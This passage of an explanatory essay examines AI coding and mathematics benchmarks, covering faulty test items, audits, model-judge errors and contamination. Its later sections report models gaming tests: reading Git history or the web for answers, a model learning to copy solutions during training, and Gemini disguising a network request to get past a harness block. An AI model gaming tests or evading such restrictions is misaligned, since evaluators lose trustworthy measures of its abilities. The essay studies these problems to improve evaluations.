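The choice of tasks can also affect the gaps between models' scores. If every model solves the same 40 tasks out of 100 and no model solves another 45, the models can differ only on the remaining 15, and all the scores fall between 40% and 55%. Replacing some of the 85 uninformative tasks with ones that only the strongest models can solve would widen the gaps. Cognition changed the tasks, their size and the criteria at once, so its table can't show how much each change contributed.

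The harness may also affect the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition runs models in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and its own Devin.

Wider gaps make models easier to tell apart, but they do not make the benchmark more valid. Version 2.0 is the better measure of mergeable code if the new criteria reflect what maintainers require, but if some of them reflect one maintainer's taste, it partly measures how well models guess that taste.

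Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin, a coding agent, and SWE-2 in the table is its own model. It also keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they suit its products. The scores are somewhat reassuring, because SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. Still, Cognition sells a service that works from short, informal requests, argues that coding agents should work this way, and built the benchmark around that ability.

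### Rebuilding a whole program

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can read the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program with any input to see the output. It has to guess almost nothing about what the user wants, because it can try any command that the documentation leaves unclear.

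The 25 programs include Unix utilities, programming language interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the model's version must reproduce the original's output exactly on all of them. On average, Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that the model can't store the right answers in a table. It also grades the finished program on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so that the new program can't call the original.

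Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one for a rarely used command that handles dates. Epoch reasonably calls them near-perfect, but gotree remains unsolved because MirrorCode requires a program to pass every test. That requirement makes a benchmark very hard when there are this many tests. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one would pass all 2,001 only about 14% of the time.

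The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%. Launch scores are not comparable with those on Epoch's current leaderboard, which uses only the 15 medium and large programs, requires the model to rebuild each in two programming languages, and limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The 19-day run in The Decoder's headline, which cost $2,600, would exceed that time limit.

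Success on MirrorCode is good evidence that a model can keep a very large project consistent over days of work. But the benchmark doesn't test deciding what to build, which takes up much of the time in real projects, and nobody reads the resulting code. The original programs are open-source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised, which suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the results.

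### Tasks written from scratch

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, tests models on changing existing projects but does not reuse old pull requests. Its 113 tasks cover 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. A model therefore cannot have learned a solution from the project's history, as it could with SWE-bench.

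Datacurve also wrote new tests. According to *DeepSWE*, they check the behaviour described in the prompt and accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever names or structure it uses. Grading does not use the reference solution. When the model finishes, the harness extracts its changes and applies them to a fresh copy of the project, so nothing else the model did to its working environment can affect the result.

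The tasks were new when Datacurve released them, but the published dataset includes the reference solutions, so later models could train on them.

DeepSWE and FrontierCode also show that the size of a change is a poor guide to difficulty. Lu and colleagues found that the solutions in the first version of FrontierCode were smaller than those in DeepSWE, yet models did worse on FrontierCode. FrontierCode's extra difficulty comes from its quality criteria.

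### Why a model can lead on one benchmark and trail on another

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro with the highest score, 67.2%. The same model scored only 16.7% on sudo L7, a test of engineering judgment from the data company Surge AI, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. The 60 tasks in sudo L7 require models to choose a design, notice hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code should still not be released.

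The simplest explanation is that the two benchmarks measure different skills. Suppose model A meets all the stated requirements of a task 80% of the time and all the unstated ones 30% of the time, while model B manages 75% and 60%. Model A scores higher on a benchmark that checks only stated requirements, by 80% to 75%. If the two skills are independent, model B scores higher on a benchmark that checks both, by 45% to 24%. Model A would look like the best coding model on one benchmark and a poor one on the other, even though both results are accurate.

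A model can also trail by less when the tasks are easier. Kimi K3, an earlier model than K3.1 Pro, trailed Opus 5.5 by 27.8 points on FrontierCode 2.0 but by only 8.6 on a set of Kotlin programming tasks. On tasks for Rails, a framework for building websites, it scored 90% in Kryukov and Petrov (2026), against 92% for the leaders. That test had only 63 runs per model, so the two-point gap amounts to a single run.

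The limits a harness sets can also favour one model over another. The Terminal-Bench team found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on version 3.0, but that Fable takes fewer actions and uses more tokens. A limit on actions would therefore hurt Sol more, while a limit on tokens would hurt Fable more. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* limits each attempt on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 500 actions.

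Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of coding agents but 2 to 3 points lower on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. Differences this small could easily be due to chance and need no special explanation.

### Which benchmark to choose

A company buying a coding model should start with the benchmark closest to its own work. A team that writes detailed specifications can learn more from Terminal-Bench, while FrontierCode suits a team that gives the model short requests and wants to merge its code with little review.

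Kotlin (2026) publishes the cost per task alongside the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% of the tasks at $0.84 each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 67.7% at $0.08 each. Opus costs $0.76 more per task and fails 7.6 percentage points less often, so it is cheaper overall if each failure costs the company more than $10 to find and repair. An hour of a programmer's time costs far more than that, so Opus may well save money.

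A large company can build its own benchmark by applying the SWE-bench method to its private code. It already has old bug reports, fixes and tests, and models are unlikely to have seen them. The company would still have to check that the tests accept correct solutions that differ from the original fix.

A forecaster needs a benchmark that leaves room for improvement and stays the same long enough to show a trend. MirrorCode is a good choice because its programs vary widely in size, and Epoch has estimated how long people would take to build some of them. It can support a forecast such as "models will rebuild programs of this size by next year". FrontierCode 2.0 is a useful complement because it tests code quality and how well models handle incomplete instructions, which MirrorCode does not. Terminal-Bench is harder to use for trends because its team removes tasks once every model can solve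 them, so joining scores from different versions would make progress look slower than it was.

A safety evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, so long tasks with large budgets are more useful than short tasks with small budgets. MirrorCode suits this purpose, and Terminal-Bench adds tasks in security and machine learning. But many of the remaining errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are refusals, and the team removed two tasks because models refused them. A refusal counts as a failure even if the model could do the task, so an evaluator should run such tests with the model's safeguards off, or at least count refusals separately.

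FrontierCode's headline score is less suitable for this purpose. A model could score zero on a task because a maintainer would not approve of the style, even though the code works, and someone who uses a model to write malicious software does not care about that approval. A safety evaluator who uses FrontierCode should look at the behavioural test results separately from the scope and quality results.

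## Finding and correcting faulty problems and faulty grading

When a model fails an item, the mistake may be in the item or the grader. Auditors look for such mistakes by comparing each item's prompt, reference answer and grader with models' answers. Usually several people judge an item independently and someone else settles their disagreements. The maintainers can then repair or remove the faulty items, or abandon the benchmark.

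Checking one hard item can take an expert hours, so auditors often start with the items that models fail. This choice affects what they find. Audits of SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro between February and July 2026 all found far more faults than the builders' own checks had suggested.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct fixes

After the record score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited the benchmark to learn whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

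The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow, requiring one particular way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests were too wide, checking for things the problem description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The tests for the item pylint-4551 are too narrow. The task is to make Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, include type hints, which show what kind of data a variable should hold. The tests import a new function, `get_annotation`, that does not appear in the bug report, so a solution that uses another name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

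The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task describes. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. According to the bug report, the function misses the root 0 when the remainder is 0. But the programmer's change fixed three bugs and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three fixes, but the model receives a description of only one. OpenAI saw models make the requested fix correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

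By July, OpenAI had renamed these categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The second name implies that the prompt is at fault rather than the tests. Either can be at fault, since a maintainer could repair sympy-18199 by deleting the extra tests or describing the other two bugs in the prompt.

### SWE-bench Pro: two reviews of the same tasks

SWE-bench Pro's builders had tried to prevent these faults by having people clarify the task descriptions and add a list of requirements, so that a correct solution would pass the tests. The audit that led OpenAI to stop recommending the benchmark appeared on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

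In the second audit, OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks (39%), which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

One review used AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The agents could inspect each project's files and run its tests, which helped them tell whether a missing detail was easy to infer from the surrounding code. After several agents examined a task, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

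In the other review, five engineers examined each flagged task, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

The reviewers sorted the faults into four categories:

| Fault | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct solutions fail |
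| Underspecified prompt | Correct solutions to the stated task fail |
| Low-coverage tests, which check too little | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading prompt | Models that follow the instructions fail |

Neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers also saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which ones they were, would have helped with both problems.

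The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose them in only 4.1%. Such tests are easy to miss because nothing appears to go wrong when a model passes.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

A random sample is better for finding lenient tests because it includes tasks that models pass. In February 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, one independent reviewer used Claude to check 100 random Pro tasks and found that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the model has to change the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a program that still requires one can pass.

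The same reviewer found a task whose tests require a bug. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, once had an "is not one of" operator that did the same thing as "is one of". The developers later fixed it, but Pro uses the tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is true, but the test requires false, so a model that writes the operator correctly will fail.

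Datacurve, which built the rival benchmark DeepSWE, estimates that Pro's grading produces 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the method and gives slightly different figures. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model judged whether each solution worked. Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

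Datacurve has an interest in this result, and 900 attempts at 30 tasks give much less information than attempts at 900 different tasks would. The rejection rate also can't apply to the strongest models on the whole benchmark. If Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, even a perfect model would score only 76%, but the record is 80.3%. Either the tests for those 30 tasks were worse than average, or the best models are better at producing the particular solutions the tests accept.

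### How faulty items change a score

A simple formula helps to work out what a score means when some items are faulty:

$$s = (1-b)a + bg$$

Here *s* is the score, *b* is the share of faulty items, *a* is the pass rate on sound items and *g* is the pass rate on faulty ones. The benchmark gives *s* and auditors estimate *b*, but most readers want to know *a*.

The record score of 80.3% on Pro shows that a model can pass faulty items. Passing every sound task would earn only 70 points, so at least 10.3 points must come from the broken 30% of tasks. The model therefore passed at least 10.3/30, or 34%, of the broken tasks. This minimum falls to 28% with the agents' estimate of *b* and rises to 42% with the engineers'. If the model passed a more plausible 90% of the sound tasks, it also passed about 58% of the broken ones.

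A model can pass a broken task because the tests are lenient, because it guesses the function name they expect, or because it has memorised the original fix. A pass on a broken task is therefore weak evidence of programming skill.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If models could pass none of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at the record of 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the sound problems. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If a model scoring 80.9% had passed 31 of the 82 faulty problems, it would have solved only 89% of the sound ones. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether models had solved nearly all the sound problems or still failed one in nine.

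As models improve, faulty items make up a larger share of their failures, because better models solve more of the sound items but still fail the impossible ones. Suppose 16.4% of items are faulty and no model can pass them. When a model solves 40% of the sound items, about 25% of its failures are on faulty ones. When it solves 95% of the sound items, that share rises to about 80%. The same benchmark can therefore work quite well for weak models but be almost useless for strong ones.

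Auditing failures is therefore an efficient way to find faults, but auditing only failures pushes scores up. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound items, ten whose tests reject every solution and ten whose tests accept every solution. A model that writes correct solutions 60% of the time will pass 48 of the sound items and all ten lenient ones, for a score of 58%. Auditors who study only its failures will find and remove the ten overly strict items. The model's score is then 58 out of 90, or 64%, so it has gone from 2 points too low to 4 points too high. Removing the lenient items as well would give the correct 60%.

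OpenAI's audit of Verified has this weakness because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems it found are therefore a minimum for the whole benchmark, and some of the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may have tests that accept wrong fixes.

Faulty items can also affect comparisons between models. If two models pass them equally often, the order stays the same but the gap shrinks. With 43% of items faulty, as in Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath, a 10-point gap on the sound items becomes a 5.7-point gap in the overall score. If one model passes more of the faulty items, the order can change. Suppose 30% of items are faulty, model A passes 90% of the sound items and 30% of the faulty ones, and model B passes 85% and 50%. Model B would lead by 74.5% to 72%, even though model A does better on the sound items.

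### FrontierMath: from a 7% error estimate to 42%

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of these flags were right and began a thorough human review. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed corrections and removals covering 42% of problems. As with SWE-bench Pro, the final human count was higher than the AI-assisted one.

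Epoch AI's earlier error rate estimates of 7% and 10% were far too low. Even in October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

Expert review probably missed so many errors because the problems are so hard. A reviewer who would need days to solve a problem will usually read the author's solution and look for mistakes, which is a weaker check than solving it independently. Models can attempt every problem many times, and their answers can expose an error. For example, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that it had marked several models wrong on one of its public sample problems because the problem statement contained a mistake. The models had correctly answered the problem as written.

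High error rates also occur outside mathematics and programming. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions. FutureHouse blamed the incentive the benchmark's builders had used to collect questions.

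### Repairing a problem and its old scores

The right way to update old scores depends on whether the fault was in the grading or the problem. Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, before the main audit. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the answers it had on file, and five model configurations each gained a point. The other had a faulty problem statement. The models had been answering a different question, so Epoch ran them on the corrected problem.

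To save work, it did this only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved the problem. A weaker model might have solved it too, but those models were left out, so the shortcut slightly favoured the stronger ones. Each problem was worth 2.1 points at the time.

Models can lose marks because of technical failures rather than faulty problems. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, the developer's server kept failing on three of the 48 problems, and Epoch marked them as incorrect after at least ten retries. The model scored 19%, but could have scored as high as 25% if it had received and solved all three.

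### FrontierMath scores before and after the correction

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the June correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking similar. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% (17 of 48 problems) on the old Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's score on the corrected version as 72.5%, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75%.

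Digital Applied attributes most of this 37-point rise to the correction. That is plausible, but it requires generous assumptions. If the two public Tier 4 problems were sound and GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems, it would have solved 17 of the 29 sound ones, or 59%. Epoch removed seven of the faulty problems and corrected 12, leaving 41 private problems. If the corrected problems were also about as hard as the other 29, GPT-5.5 would score about 59% on the new version, a rise of 23 points. If it solved all 12, it would score 71%, a rise of 35 points.

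The higher figure is more plausible than it looks because the problems Epoch corrected may be easier than average for models. An AI reviewer is most likely to notice a wrong answer when it can work out the right one. Different test settings could explain the remainder, as could luck, since the new score has a standard error of about 7 points. The correction would explain less of the rise if GPT-5.5 had passed some of the faulty problems in their original form.

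GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 100%, which LLM Reference lists as an Epoch run, shows that a model can now pass every private Tier 4 problem. The score is also good evidence that the recorded answers are correct, but it isn't proof, because AI helped find the errors and a later model could share a mistake that earlier models made.

### How much of FrontierMath was really out of reach?

The correction also changes the meaning of Epoch's October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time. Epoch started from the 57% of problems in Tiers 1–3 that some model had solved, then added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for other models. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably too hard for those models.

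But about 43% of the problems in these tiers were faulty. The formula also works for the share of problems solved at least once, so it can show what the 57% figure implies about the sound problems:

| Faulty problems solved at least once | Sound problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 57% | 57% |

In the top row, the models of 2025 had already solved almost every sound problem, and errors account for the whole limit on their scores. In the bottom row, models solved faulty problems just as often as sound ones, so the errors did not affect their scores.

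The truth is probably between these extremes. Lucky guesses are rare on FrontierMath, so a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer on file by accident. The rise in scores after the correction also suggests that models seldom passed faulty problems. But a model may still find the intended answer to some of them, for example when a problem leaves out an assumption that specialists would take for granted. The top row looks too optimistic, because the much stronger Claude Fable 5 still failed 13% of the corrected problems in June 2026.

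If models had solved 20% of the faulty problems, and those problems were otherwise no harder than the sound ones, errors would account for about 27 of the 43 percentage points unsolved, leaving about 16% of the benchmark unsolved because of difficulty. That is close to Epoch's estimate of 20%, but Epoch reached its figure by underestimating the errors and overestimating how many of the original problems models could pass. Models would have had to solve at least 30% of the faulty problems to reach the 70% limit on the original set.

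On 12 June, Epoch published Fable 5's score of 87% on the corrected version of Tiers 1–3, well above the 70% Epoch had projected for the middle of 2026. On the old version, even a model that solved every sound problem but passed none of the faulty ones would have scored 57%, and people would probably have concluded that progress in AI mathematics had stalled.

### Errors by model judges

FrontierMath checks answers with a program, but many mathematics benchmarks let models answer in ordinary text, which another language model then compares with a reference answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this kind of grading on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems.

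Ballon and colleagues began by cleaning the problems. A mathematician read the whole set twice and edited 647 problems (14.6%). The team also set aside 247 problems, including some of the edited ones, that the usual grading can't handle. Some refer to a missing picture, while others ask for a proof or an estimate although the grader checks only for an exact answer. The team called the cleaned collection Omni-MATH-2.

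They then had two judges mark five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. The judges were Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's builders had trained for the purpose, and the more capable GPT-5 mini. The choice of judge changed the ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini did the marking. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge's scores ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's to 4 points above, depending on the model.

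The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where neither the problem nor the reference answer was faulty. This rate applies only to disagreements, which made up 8% of all answers. Usually Omni-Judge marked equal expressions as different, and in one case it rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

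GPT-5 mini, the better judge, also made mistakes. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs but leaves out others, such as 9 and 2, for which 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a correct general description of all the pairs, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had instructions to trust the reference answer. In total, the mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three badly posed problems among the 100 cases. They had not set out to check the reference answers, so the rest of the set probably contains more errors.

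Ballon and colleagues recommend using several judges for disputed answers and allowing marks other than right and wrong. Extra judges will help with difficult algebra, but they won't catch an error that all the judges make. On 28 of the problems with missing pictures, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so a tester who looked only at disagreements would have found one of the 28 grading mistakes.

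## Keeping test answers out of training data and out of reach

Sound problems and careful grading are of little use if the model has access to the answers. A developer may have trained it on text that includes them, or the model may find them during the test.

Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train models on vast amounts of public text and code. The solution to a SWE-bench problem can appear there as a later version of the program, a pull request or an entry in the release notes. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, also count it as contamination when a developer uses benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. The developer then keeps whichever version happens to suit the test, even though the model has never seen the answers.

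| How the answer reaches the model | How testers can detect it |
|---|---|
| The training data included it | Ask the model to recall it; compare scores on old and new problems, or on exposed and held-out ones |
| The developer tuned the model to the benchmark | Compare with other tests of the same skill |
| The files supplied for the test include it | Read the log of the run; remove the files and run again |
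| The model finds it on the web | Read the log; block the network and run again |

### Asking models what they remember

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memory of the benchmark. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of the model under test. GPT-5 could change the instructions, reword its questions or write the first words of a reply for the model to continue. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the tested model had revealed, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adapted its approach.

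Because GPT-5 had the gold patch, its questions could have given away the answer. A second judge checked the strong cases for this, and people reviewed the cases that OpenAI published.

Of the three published cases, Gemini's is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of the Django username problem, and Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the corrected pattern, which ends in `\Z`.

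GPT-5.2 received a few words from another Django bug report, about a login function that queries the database even when it has no username. The model identified the right file and function and wrote the two lines of the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. But it put the lines too early in the function, although OpenAI calls its answer the exact gold patch. In the real fix, the function first checks for the username under other names, such as an email field. GPT-5.2's version would return before this check and reject some valid logins.

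Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The solution was to delete those lines, so any model taking the test can read them in the unfixed code. Claude had evidently trained on Astropy's code, but quoting these lines is weak evidence that it had memorised the solution.

OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of the description for some problems, but it does not give a rate. A strong result is good evidence that a model was exposed to that problem, but a failed probe is weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model may know things that 15 turns don't bring out. The results also can't be used to rank the developers by contamination since, as OpenAI acknowledges, the three models probably differ in ability. Running the same probe on problems newer than the models' training data would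 be a useful control, because it would show how often the judges report memory of problems the models can't have seen.

It is harder to show that memory raised a score. OpenAI's best evidence comes from one of the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved. The problem's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes a statement that Django added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. Memory helps especially on faulty problems like this one, because skill alone won't supply the missing name. But the model may have learned the name from Django's public release notes, in which case removing every copy of SWE-bench from its training data would have made no difference.

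OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

### Using problems newer than the model

A model can't have trained on problems written after its training ended, so Balunovic and colleagues test models on new mathematics competitions, usually within hours or days of the event. By late 2025 they had covered 162 problems from seven competitions. On competitions whose problems have final answers, each model attempts every problem four times, and the leaderboard flags any model released after the competition.

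Balunovic and colleagues also used this approach to look for contamination in AIME, an American competition. Models did better on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones, but the 2024 problems might have been easier. To allow for this, they compared the scores of human contestants at the same rank in each year. If contestants at a given rank scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, for example, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models beat this prediction by 10–20%, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, beat it by about 40%. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition that developers are less likely to have trained on.

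This method assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and people equally, which is doubtful for any single problem but more reasonable across thirty problems. It would also fail to detect contamination in a model that had trained on both years.

New problems are not always original. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these problems were easy and hardly affected the results.

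The protection also weakens as newer models are released. GPT-5 has the highest average in the paper's main table, 91.3% over four competitions, but it came out in August 2025, after all four had taken place. It may still not have seen the problems, because training data often ends months before a model's release. The release date is a cautious cut-off that anyone can check, whereas the date the training data ended usually comes from the developer.

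*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) names SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench as coding benchmarks that similarly keep adding new bug reports. Such benchmarks need a steady supply of suitable problems, and each new batch may be easier or harder than the last. Human competitions also have a limited range of difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues (2025) expected models to saturate final-answer competitions as early as 2026.

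Benchmark builders who publish their problems can still try to keep them out of training data. OpenAI recommends protecting the files with a password, which stops automated collection, and asks developers to filter strictly for canary strings, which are long random strings included in the benchmark's files. A canary string works only if every copy of the benchmark keeps it and every developer filters for it. Testers can also use it to detect contamination, because a model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on a page that contains it. Passwords and canary strings don't cover the original sources of the problems, such as Django's own code and release notes.

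### Answers that models find during the test

SWE-bench Pro originally supplied each software project with its full history in Git, a program that records each change to the code as a "commit". That history included the later commit with the solution, so a model could list all the commits with one command and display the solution with another.

Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Most other models did not use the history.

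Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look up solutions, because it rewards whatever passes the tests. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a model at the AI company Poolside that learned to do this during training. Its SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly.

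The largest study comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro runs without knowing which had passed. The model had found the solution on the public web in 57% of the runs and had taken it from the Git history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the solution. Cursor then removed the Git history, restricted network access and reran the tests.

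| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the problems it looked up without doing so. It scored 87 on SWE-bench Pro, with about 55 points from retrieved solutions and the other 32 from solutions it worked out itself. With restricted access it scored 73, so it could still solve about three-quarters of the problems it had looked up. Dan and colleagues found a similar result for a model that had passed 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or 68%.

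Retrieval can still badly distort comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points with open access but only 6 with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent lead came from looking up answers.

Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Some results will change by chance on a second run, but these changes should be about equally common in both directions, so the imbalance is far too large to be due to chance.

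In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised GPT-5.5's score from 65 to 76, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 73.

Testers have closed these routes with varying thoroughness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes moving the history to a hidden folder and blocking five GitHub addresses. A model could still search the disk or find a copy of the code on another site, and CAIS acknowledges that its fixes may be incomplete. Cursor removes the history until grading and blocks all sites except those that distribute software packages, though these could offer a later release of the project with the bug already fixed. Dan and colleagues let the test environment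 contact only the server that runs the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to another site as traffic to that server, and the harness blocked it.

Auditors can also search the logs for signs of retrieval. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several, including downloads of files ending in `.patch`, web searches for a bug report's exact title, and the command `git log -S`, which searches a project's history for a piece of text.

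Blocking network access doesn't prevent a model from reproducing solutions it memorised in training. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro with the network closed, but the solutions had all been public before the model's release, and Dan and colleagues accept that their method can't rule out memorisation.

### When looking things up is legitimate

Programmers and mathematicians look things up all the time, so a test that forbids this measures a narrower skill than the one they use at work. A reasonable rule is to allow any information that would be available when someone uses the model on a new problem. A programmer with a new bug can read the documentation and the project's past commits, but can't read the fix, because nobody has written it yet.

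By this rule, it is best to cut off the Git history at the date of the bug report. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a harness that does this. Cursor and CAIS hide the earlier history too, which is simpler but removes commits that might explain why the code is written as it is. The web has no such cut-off, so most testers have to choose between allowing access to all of it or none. FrontierMath Erdős partly provides one with its offline collection of papers dated up to 2022.

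Epoch AI allowed web search when it tested three models on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in October 2025, reasoning that the problems were not public and that mathematicians are also allowed to consult papers. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI found that the model had apparently come across a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

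Using the preprint seems legitimate. It was relevant earlier research, available to anyone working on the problem, and finding obscure results is a valuable skill in mathematics. Copying a bug fix from a later commit is different because that commit is the exact answer to the test question. But the preprint makes the success weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro could have devised the missing argument itself, and suggests that the problem was easier than its author thought. Epoch handled this well by counting the solution and reporting how the model found it.

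### Private sets and how private they are

Benchmark builders can also keep problems secret, but "private" can mean several things.

| Arrangement | Example | What a developer could still do |
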